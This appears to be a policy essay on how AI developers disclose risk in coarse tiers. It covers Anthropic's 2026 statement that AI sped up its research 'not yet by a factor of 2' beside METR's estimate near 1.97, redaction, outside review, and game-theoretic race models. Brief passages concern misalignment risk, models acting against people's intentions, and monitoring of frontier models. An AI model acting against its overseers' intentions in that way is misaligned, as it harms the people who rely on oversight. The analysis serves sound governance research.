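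Reporting anonymous results by skill level is a good way to tell a minister how fast the technology is moving. "Apprentice-level" means more to most people than a score on a test they have never heard of, and developers may give the institute better access if its reports don't embarrass them. But readers can't tell which company needs attention, or whether a single expert-level success came from a model that completes 5% of such tasks or 40%. Customers can't use the results to choose a safer product, and researchers can't check them against the developer's own system card. The institute knows which model is which, so the government loses much less information through anonymity than everyone else does.

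### Who draws the line

Officials can often do more with a tier than with a score. To use Astra's 63.11% on the virology test, an official would need to know that human experts averaged 22.1%, decide what a written test shows about making weapons, and choose suitable safeguards. With a "High" rating, those decisions have already been made. The tonnage bands in REACH are similarly useful because a company's duties change at the band limits.

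Under REACH, lawmakers set the boundaries between bands, and a company can weigh its chemicals to find its band. An AI developer, by contrast, defines the tiers, picks the tests, sets the passing scores and decides whether its own model has passed. OpenAI set preliminary thresholds for three new tests for its Critical tier in biology after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said each was difficult to set. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, the company may move the threshold if it judges that the critical level is still distant.

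Both companies can also relax the safeguards attached to a tier if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker protection. OpenAI says it would do this only if it announced the change and the overall risk didn't rise meaningfully. A regulator therefore can't assume that a model rated "High" has a fixed set of safeguards.

Outside reviewers have made similar complaints. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's framework gives no details of the tests behind its tiers. OpenAI's system cards now provide many of these details, but only after the company has made its decision.

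Astra is some evidence that self-assessment can work, since OpenAI rated its own model Critical, the most burdensome tier, and delayed parts of its development. However, OpenAI would have found it hard to explain away working attacks on a well-defended browser, and a Critical rating also advertises how capable a model is. Borderline cases are a better test of a company's honesty, where the result can depend on how the company counts 16 unanswered questions. The EU's AI Office can check such cases because it receives the full model report and has the power to evaluate the model itself.

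## Anthropic's 2026 risk report: a speed-up stated only as below a factor of two

Anthropic had a borderline case of its own in its August 2026 risk report, where it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the report and in November described some of the figures behind that statement, so the public can now compare the statement with those figures.

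### Why a factor of two mattered

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyze the results. If this produces better models sooner, those models can speed up the research further. People then have less time to study each generation before the next one arrives.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this, which it calls "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the version in effect since July 2026, the company meets the threshold when two things are true:

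- It observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
- The cause is plausibly AI automating the research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The threshold of 2 is somewhat arbitrary, since research at 1.9 times the old pace is about as worrying as research at 2.1 times. But Anthropic chose that threshold, so readers of the August report had good reason to want to know how close the company was to it.

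Anthropic's February report argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR (2026) objected that this overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it could do all of the work. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes since February.

### The public sentence and the private estimate

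Anthropic's August report came out on the 14th and covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most readers of "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably have concluded that the company was below its threshold, without knowing by how much.

According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

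METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but concluded that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public wording left out how close the estimate was to 2. "Faster, but not yet by a factor of 2" fits any speed-up between 1 and 2, so a reader with no other information might have guessed the midpoint, 1.5. By the 1.97 indicator, Anthropic was 97% of the way from no speed-up to the threshold. Arguably worse, the wording also left out the company's doubt about whether the speed-up was above or below 2.

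### METR's own estimate

METR made a separate estimate for October. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

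METR's access was unusually good but had limits. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models itself.

The table gives METR's estimates of how fast Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025.

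| Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2x, but 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised it |
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Benchmark analysis under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Benchmark analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4x |

The benchmark estimates use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of which models to include, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that the scores for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

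Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller on messier work. The METR team also wasn't unanimous about the overall figure.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

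Outsiders can't check most of the reasons for this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions but redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions would be hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

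The public therefore learned much more about the number in November than in August, but still little about its basis. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, notes that Anthropic redacted its reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI. Mowshowitz complains that METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration was also redacted.

### Faster at what, and compared with when

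The meaning of "faster by a factor of 2" depends on the baseline. Anthropic's threshold compares current progress with the fastest sustained progress before AI helped much. The August sentence seems to compare current research with what it would be without AI, at least as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) paraphrased it.

METR's October figures show that the difference could matter. If progress had doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, then progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. AI was therefore making progress

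2.0 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

times as fast as it would otherwise have been. On these numbers, Anthropic could have repeated its August sentence truthfully in October, even though its models were by then improving at twice the old rate.

The size of the increase also depends on the earlier period chosen for comparison. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. The policy partly avoids this by using the fastest sustained period, but METR's figures cover the whole period from March 2024.

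Research can also speed up much more than the models improve. Cotra explains this with a simple calculation. A model's capabilities depend on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose each used to contribute half of the growth. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

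0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2.

If methods used to contribute two-thirds of the growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times. But better methods depend on both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power doesn't grow any faster, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

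In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity. Still, the figure is roughly what Cotra's calculation would predict for a company whose models are improving twice as fast. Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this to mean a gain of about 40x and argued that this would much more than double progress. The October figures seem to support Redwood Research's argument.

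So 12, 2 and 1.7 could all describe the same company in the same month. A company that publishes a coarse figure has to state what the figure measures. Otherwise, it can choose the most convenient meaning without publishing anything false.

### A threshold inside the margin of error

The range "less than 2" ends exactly at Anthropic's threshold. The same design works well for REACH's tonnage bands, but it worked badly here because Anthropic couldn't measure its speed-up nearly as precisely as a chemical company can weigh its output.

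Suppose the August estimate was 1.97, with a standard error of about 16%, which is roughly what METR's benchmark interval implies. The chance that the true speed-up was above 2 would then be about 46%. If Anthropic was right that its estimate was probably too high, and 1.85 was a better guess, the chance would still be about 31%. "Not yet by a factor of 2" fairly described the company's best guess but made it sound like an established fact.

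A company could report a result as above or below a threshold only when its whole margin of error is on that side. METR's interval runs from 21% below its estimate to 47% above. With the same margins, Anthropic could say "below 2" if its estimate was under about 1.36, and "above 2" if it was over about 2.5. Anything in between would be too close to call. A gap this wide suggests that a threshold of exactly 2 is hard to apply with the measurements available. But "too close to call" would have been accurate in August, and more useful to a regulator deciding whether to look more closely.

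The threshold also counts progress that Anthropic expects, so a statement about the present can't establish whether the company has met it. In early November Anthropic said in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it already had. On November 10 Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

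The public documents thus went from "not yet" to "met" in 88 days. Much of that change may be real, since the August report covered only the period to mid-July. But readers would have been much less surprised if the August report had given the speed-up as "roughly two".

### What "roughly two" would have told a rival

Publishing the closer figure probably wouldn't have harmed Anthropic much. METR's review mentions both the central estimate just below 2 and the 1.97, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, so the company evidently didn't think in November that these numbers needed protecting. They might have been more sensitive in August, but it is hard to see how a rival could have used them.

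Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Anyone who combined this with "not yet by a factor of 2" could narrow the range to between 1.5 and 2, if the pace hadn't changed in between and both documents measured the same thing.

Anthropic has a much better case for keeping the evidence behind the number secret than for withholding the number itself. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that other labs could learn from the details how to go faster. That is plausible for details such as which research tasks AI does well, or how the company divides its computing power between experiments. But rivals couldn't learn how to achieve a speed-up of 1.97 from the figure alone. Knowing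 the figure might make them race harder, though whether it would is a question for formal models of races.

Anthropic may have had other reasons for its wording. "Roughly two" could have sounded like an admission that it had crossed its threshold, when it thought its estimate was probably too high. The company could have avoided this by publishing the private version's statement that its best estimate was just below 2 and the true figure might be higher.

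The wording matters even more because most people will see only one number. Benzinga reported in August that research was moving less than twice as fast, and AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Readers of either story needed a few more clicks to find METR's intervals.

### From "very low" to "low"

In the August report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that its models cause serious harm by acting against people's intentions. Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said it had no plans to release an internal model called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its best public model, but that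 it wasn't slowing development broadly.

Readers can tell from the new word that Anthropic thinks the risk has grown, but not whether it has doubled or grown a hundredfold. The structure of the report's argument doesn't help much, because many of its eight claims also give probabilities in words. Anthropic considers severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere "very unlikely", and considers itself "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it.

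Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean a 1% chance of misalignment and "somewhat likely" to mean a 75% chance that Anthropic's safeguards would contain it. The chance of uncontained misalignment is then 1% × 25%, or 0.25%. If another reader takes the words to mean 10% and 55%, the chance is 10% × 45%, or 4.5%. Both readers accept the same claims, but their estimates differ by a factor of 18. Many people would call a 0.25% chance of a catastrophe low, but few would say that about 4.5%.

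Anthropic's "low" describes the risk that remains after its safeguards, whereas OpenAI's "High" describes what a model can do. A dangerous model under close control and a weaker one under loose control could therefore both be "low". By using the term, Anthropic commits to a conclusion that others can dispute, but the rating doesn't specify which safeguards the company must have.

### An outside reader

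One remedy for coarse or redacted reports is to have an independent reviewer read the full version and state publicly whether the missing parts matter. METR has done this for Anthropic since at least 2025, when it read redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

This works well when METR can report that nothing important is missing, as it did in its pilot study of four companies, except where it noted otherwise. A reader who trusts METR can then treat the public version as nearly complete. For the October assessment, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the important evidence. Knowing this doesn't let readers check the conclusion, and METR itself thought they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

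An outside reader can also notice when an argument doesn't support its conclusion, even if the conclusion may be right. METR agreed with Anthropic's "very low" assessment in February because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It found that the staff survey behind the claim was too small and too loosely worded to show much, and that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no".

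Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their review. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions. But the terms matter, because if a company can veto reviews, the public can't tell whether the published ones are typical. The reviewers expected different terms in future, and for the November documents METR could at least disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact.

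METR's comments on the August sentence also came 83 days after Anthropic published it. An outside reader could help more by reviewing the public wording before publication and asking the company to change it, as auditors do with company accounts. Anthropic wouldn't have to reveal anything to the public beyond a more accurate sentence. California's SB 53 leaves the developer to explain its own redactions.

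The government could be the outside reader instead. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic's evidence. Unlike METR, Congress wouldn't need the company's permission. But it might be worse at keeping the details secret, and it would need experts to interpret the evidence.

### Agreed metrics

The other remedy is for developers to agree on what to measure and publish the results regularly. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because they don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. The think tank IFP recommends that frontier companies and industry bodies publish information on trends in automated AI research, and that Congress require transparency about how companies manage the risks.

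Anthropic already publishes some measures, but they don't show how fast research is going. The August report says that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into the company's products. That could mean 65% or 98%, and neither would show whether the code led to better models. A useful metric for the speed-up would have to specify which earlier period to compare against, which models to include and how to combine their test scores.

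It would also have to cover models the company uses internally but hasn't released. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with no lasting acceleration. The scores for internal models make that argument much harder to believe. METR's assessment includes the date on which a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Brinsa considers this one of the assessment's most useful facts because it puts unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

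Developers could disclose different metrics in different ways. They could publish the overall speed-up with its margin of error, as METR did, since this reveals nothing about their methods. They could publish the dates of internal models after a delay, as technology companies wait a year to report national security requests in the narrowest bands. How they divide computing power between kinds of experiment is probably too useful to rivals to publish, but they could share it in confidence with a regulator or an outside reader.

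A company that knows which metrics count can train its models to do well on the benchmarks or choose easier questions for its staff surveys. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options for Anthropic's survey, among other changes. These would make the survey more accurate but wouldn't stop a company that wanted a particular result. An outside reader would still have to check the data, but would no longer have to defend its own choice of models, which alone moves METR's benchmark estimate from 1.9 to 1.4.

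## What race models say about telling rivals less

A developer that reports coarsely keeps its rivals from learning exactly where it stands. That suits the developer, but its effect on everyone else's safety depends on what the rivals would do if they knew. Game theorists have studied this with models of races to build a dangerous technology. In some models, rivals take fewer risks when they know less about each other, while in others they hold back only if each can see what the other is doing.

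### The trade-off between safety and winning

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model two states racing to build something like a new weapon or a powerful AI system. Each state has a capability x, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 to 1, and any effort it puts into safety slows it down:

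performance = x − s.

The state with the better performance is more likely to win, but luck also matters. If the two performances are k₁ and k₂, then

chance that state 1 wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The number m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52% chance of winning if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and 99% if m is 50.

The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A state values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe win at 1 − η, where η measures enmity. If η is 1, a state considers its rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

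If two equally capable states both start at full safety and η is 0.9, each can expect a payoff of 0.55. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, its expected payoff rises to 0.62 when m is 6 but falls to 0.52 when m is 1. In the decisive race, where m is 6, the rival has the same reason to cut, so both keep lowering their safety. The model's formulas imply that two states that know they are equally capable settle at a safety of 2 ÷ (m × η), capped at 1. For m = 6 this is 0.37, which means a 63% chance of disaster. For m = 1 neither state cuts safety.

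### Public and private capabilities

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three conditions: states know nobody's capability, not even their own; each state knows only its own; or both capabilities are public. The race is always at least as dangerous when states know their own capability as when they know nobody's. But developers know their own test results under any disclosure rule, so the more useful comparison for designing such rules is between private and public capabilities.

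Publishing capabilities reduces competition between states that learn they are far apart, because the laggard has little chance of winning and the leader has room to be careful. But it leads states that learn they are close to sacrifice safety to get ahead. For two level states, each small sacrifice of safety raises the chance of winning by m/4 times as much, so the incentive to sacrifice safety weakens as m falls.

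If capabilities are private, a state can't tell whether it is in a close race. Strong states choose more safety because they are probably ahead, and most of the danger comes from weak states that win. This danger also grows with m, but more gradually than when capabilities are public. Public information is therefore riskier than private information only when m is high. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the switch comes at m = 6.

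They give a historical example of each effect. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range missiles, partly because Khrushchev boasted about them, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles to the Soviets' 4, so accurate public figures might have calmed the race. Accurate information had the opposite effect in 1957, when Sputnik showed Americans that the Soviets were further along than they had thought, and Eisenhower sped up the US satellite program. These examples make both effects plausible, but they don't show which is more common.

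An earlier model, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, leaves out luck, so the best performance always wins. This is the same as making m infinite. They conclude that information about capabilities increases the danger, but their own formulas give a more mixed answer. For two teams, the chance of disaster is:

| Enmity | μ | Nobody's capability known | Private | Public |
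|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Publishing capabilities makes the race more dangerous in the first row, makes no difference in the second and makes it safer in the third. The spread μ matters because private information is dangerous mainly when both teams are weak, while public information is dangerous mainly when they are close. If μ doubles, the chance that both teams are weak falls to about a quarter of what it was, but the chance that they are close falls only to about half. So even in a perfectly decisive race, keeping rivals ignorant helps only if they are hostile enough and their capabilities vary enough.

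### What happens if rivals publish bands

Neither model includes coarse disclosure. Armstrong and colleagues mention "uncertain and fuzzy" information about capability only as a possible refinement. The calculations below add bands to the same set-up. They are illustrations, not results from either paper.

Suppose the range from 0 to μ is divided into k equal bands and each rival publishes its band. Two rivals share a band with probability 1/k, and are then μ/(3k) apart on average. If their bands differ, they are μ(k + 1)/(3k) apart on average. For μ = 1:

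| Number of bands | Chance of sharing one | Average gap if shared | Average gap if different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.083 | 0.417 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.033 | 0.367 |

With no disclosure, the average gap between rivals is 0.333. If rivals learn that they are in the same one of four bands, they can infer that they are probably about four times closer than they would have guessed. Knowing that a rival is close is what makes a decisive race dangerous, and rivals can learn this from bands without seeing exact figures.

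Publishing bands can be as dangerous as publishing exact figures. Two rivals in the same band are in a smaller version of the private-information race, with capabilities spread over 0.25 instead of 1. If the best performance always wins and enmity is 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives them a 92% chance of disaster. The average for the same pairs would also be 92% if they published exact figures, but 73% if they published nothing.

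Bands can hide how close two rivals are when a band edge falls between them. With four bands, rivals at 0.24 and 0.26 publish "0 to 0.25" and "0.25 to 0.5". An outsider would expect a gap of 0.25, when the true gap is 0.02. The rivals are misled less, because each knows its own exact position. The one at 0.24 knows that the other is between 0.01 and 0.26 ahead, or 0.135 on average. That is still nearly seven times the true gap, so both might take more care. But most close rivals don't get this protection, because only about 13% of pairs within 0.083 of each other have an edge between them.

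The result depends on the bands dividing rivals fairly evenly. If nearly every developer is in an open-ended top band, such as "over 10 trillion tokens" of training text, the fact that two of them share it doesn't suggest that they are close.

### Restraint that rivals can see

In these models, each state chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what its rival does. Real developers can slow down or speed up when they see others do so. In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favor slowing down if their competitors did the same. A company in that position needs to know whether its competitors have slowed down.

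*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing a technology until they choose to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the higher the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but the risk disappears once both stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race never goes beyond a certain point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and find it best to stop too.

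This reasoning fails if firms notice a stop only after a long delay. The firm that stops first loses ground while its rival carries on, and it still faces the risk of disaster. Racing forever then becomes an equilibrium: neither firm would gain by changing its own plan, even though disaster is certain in the end. Better equilibria also exist, in which both firms stop. When firms notice quickly enough, they always stop eventually, and shortening the delay reduces the expected overshoot roughly in proportion.

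Faster detection can also do harm if firms don't trust each other. Suppose each thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and that otherwise the rival will never stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, the outcome then depends on the average time it takes to notice a stop:

- At more than about 2.3 units of time, rational firms may both stop at once, though they may also race forever.
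- Between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race to disaster.
- Below about 0.6 units, stopping at once is again possible, and endless racing is no longer certain.

In the middle range, each firm learns what the other has done quickly enough that it prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Stopping first benefits a firm only when firms learn this even faster, because a rational rival will then soon follow.

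The firms in this model detect each other's decision to stop, not each other's capability. That may explain much of the apparent conflict with the earlier models. A developer could in principle show that it is holding back without showing how capable its AI systems are.

### Hidden progress inside companies

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than a firm's top speed, and a disaster is possible only when the leading firm is ahead of safety research. The firms can race or "pace", which means moving exactly as fast as safety research does.

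In one version, each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly breaks from pacing can build up a lead before its rival reacts. If safety advances at half of full speed, a year of hidden racing gives a lead worth six months of full-speed work. Whether pacing can survive depends on the danger:

- If the risk of disaster is low, firms can't sustain pacing however short the lag.
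- At intermediate risk, pacing works only if the lag is below some limit.
- If the risk is high enough, pacing can work with any lag.

The longest workable lag increases with the risk, because racing is less tempting when it is more likely to end in disaster. With parameter values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples and a constant hazard, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 makes that lag about seven times as long.

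Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, working inside the companies, could shorten the lag. The evaluator would have to tell rivals about progress on unreleased models, the kind of information companies now tend to redact.

### How long a band can hide a change

A band creates a similar delay, because a developer can change course without leaving it. A developer whose training compute grows fourfold a year takes about 1.7 years to cross a tenfold band and 0.8 years to cross a threefold one. If the developer stops just after entering a tenfold band, rivals who see only the band can't be sure it has stopped for 1.7 years, because a developer that had kept going would still be in the same band. The delay shrinks to almost nothing if it stops just before the top edge, and the average is about 0.8 years. If the unit of time is a year, that average would be in the disastrous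 middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's example, although their numbers are only illustrative.

Wide bands also make it hard to police an agreement. Suppose two developers at the bottom of a tenfold band agree to only double their compute each year, but one secretly quadruples it. The other developer can't tell from the bands that anything is wrong until the cheat leaves the band, after 1.7 years instead of the expected 3.3. By then the cheat has about 3.2 times as much compute as the other developer.

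Other information would usually shorten these delays. Rivals can test each other's products, and outsiders already estimate the compute of many models. But a ratio or one-sided statement would work better than a wide band for checking an agreement. A developer could report every three months that it had not started a training run more than twice the size of the previous year's largest. Rivals would learn whether it was keeping its promise, but not how much compute it had. They would need someone they trusted to check the statement, since a developer that broke the agreement might also lie about it.

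### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 338 participants, paired up, each played a technology company in a race. In each round, players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid 1.4 more units of money whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 units.

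Unsafe choices increased the chance that the winner would have a setback and lose everything. That chance was 10%, 60% or 90% for a player who always chose Unsafe, depending on the version of the game, and half that for a player who chose it half the time.

The results didn't support the hypotheses Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. People chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices.

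The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The clearest was imitation. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 80 to 90% higher when the rival had just chosen Unsafe than when both players had chosen Safe and were level. This fits the idea that restraint depends on seeing others show it.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of a player's lead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses, and barely (p = 0.048). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated odds rose slightly with the player's lead. The search was exploratory, so another experiment would have to confirm the result before anyone based a disclosure rule on it.

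The experiment also couldn't test coarse disclosure, because players always saw each other's exact progress. The game had no shared disaster either, since only the player who took the risks could suffer a setback. A version that showed some players only a range for their rival's position would test bands directly.

### What contest organizers should reveal

Economists have asked a similar question about promotions at work. In *Information Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament*, Aoyagi (2010) considers two workers competing over two stages. After the first, the employer knows who is ahead and by how much, and can announce all of this, none of it, or something in between, such as a range.

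As in the race models, learning that the contest is close makes both workers try harder, and learning that one is far ahead typically makes both relax. Which effect is stronger depends on the marginal cost of effort. The employer gets the most effort by announcing nothing if that cost rises ever more steeply, and by announcing everything if it rises ever more slowly. Announcing ranges never gets more effort than the better of these two policies.

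An employer wants more effort, but a regulator worried about a race may want less, so the same mathematics implies opposite policies for them. If marginal costs rise ever more steeply, the regulator should make the exact lead public, because this minimizes average effort. But full disclosure also makes very close races more intense, and a regulator might care more about those few races than about the average.

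Goltsman and Mukherjee (2011), in *Interim Performance Feedback in Multistage Tournaments*, find a case for partial disclosure. In their model, the employer should reveal the interim results only if all the workers have done badly. The AI equivalent might be a regulator that announces only that no developer has yet reached some capability. This would keep individual developers' positions private, but it could keep them all trying to reach that capability first.

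News of success can also encourage rivals by showing that a goal is possible. *Designing Dynamic Contests* includes uncertainty about whether anyone can reach the goal, and finds that the best disclosure policy depends on whether this encouragement outweighs the effect of competition. This could matter in AI, where rivals may learn from a tier such as "Critical" that a dangerous capability is within reach, even if the tier reveals nothing about how to build it.

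### When coarse grades inform the public better

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, give a reason for coarse reporting that doesn't depend on a race. Suppose a nonprofit certifies the quality of products and wants the public to know as much as possible. Firms know their own quality, but applying for a certificate takes time and money. A mediocre firm won't apply for an exact grade that shows it is mediocre, but it may well apply for a "pass" that it shares with better firms.

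In their simplest example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If applying costs a firm as much as 0.4 of quality is worth to it, the results are:

| Grading scheme | Firms that apply | Public's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grade | Top 20% | 0.043 |
| Pass at 0.5 or above | Top 50% | 0.021 |
| Pass at 0.4, exact grade above 0.8 | Top 60% | 0.011 |

Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that, in their model, some coarseness always beats exact grading. With coarser grades, the public learns less about some of the firms that apply, but gains more from the extra firms that take part.

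The argument applies only if firms can refuse to take part. Harbaugh and Rasmusen examined environmental labels in OECD countries and found that only five of 174 voluntary labels gave exact or finely divided grades, whereas all five mandatory labels did. Coarse reporting could likewise persuade AI developers to disclose figures they now withhold altogether, such as training compute. But the argument doesn't give a regulator a reason to accept coarse figures if it can already demand exact ones.

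Even for voluntary disclosure, the model doesn't fit AI developers perfectly. Firms in the model want to look as good as possible, but AI developers don't always want to report a high number. More compute may impress investors and also bring an AI system under stricter rules. On the other hand, disclosure can hurt an AI developer partly because it informs rivals. If reporting a band reduces that harm, it could attract even more developers than the model suggests.

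### Vague words that nobody can check

Coarse messages can also arise without anyone designing them. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, an informed person sends a message that the listener can't verify, and the two want somewhat different decisions. The listener can believe only broad categories, because the sender would always slant an exact claim.

Suppose a developer's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and it would like a regulator to act as if the risk were 0.1 lower than it is. In the standard version of the model, the most it can credibly say is whether the risk is below or above 0.7. A developer at 0.7 would like the regulator to act as if the risk were 0.6. The regulator will assume an average of 0.35 if it hears "below" and 0.85 if it hears "above". These are equally far from 0.6, so the developer has no reason to lie. If the developer tried to give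 an exact figure, it would understate the risk by 0.1, and the regulator would know this.

This may describe a developer's own rating of its risk as "low" quite well, because outsiders can't easily check the rating and the developer would usually like to appear safer. It describes training compute poorly, since the EU's AI Office can ask for the exact number and fine a developer that misleads it. The remedy for coarse messages of this kind is verification, because asking a developer to be more precise wouldn't alone make its answer more believable.

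### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

AI developers face a trade-off between safety and speed. OpenAI paused some work on GPT-6 Astra and accepted higher computing costs to monitor the model. But safety can also help a company compete, because customers want AI systems that follow instructions and don't leak their data. Race models that count all safety as lost performance probably exaggerate the temptation to cut corners.

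Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology builds on an existing one and developers can predict what their investments will achieve. AI seems to fit this description reasonably well, because performance rises fairly regularly with compute. However, several companies sell advanced models at the same time, and being first with one model hasn't ended the competition. AI companies look more like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which keep earning profits that depend on their relative positions, than like two states competing for a single prize. That could change if AI that automates research gave the leader a lasting advantage. There would then be a stronger case for hiding that rivals are close, but also a greater need to see whether they were holding back.

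The effect of publishing capabilities also depends on the number of developers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, publishing raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%. With five teams, which is closer to the number at the frontier, their formulas give about 67% whether or not capabilities are published, because competition among that many teams is already so dangerous in this model.

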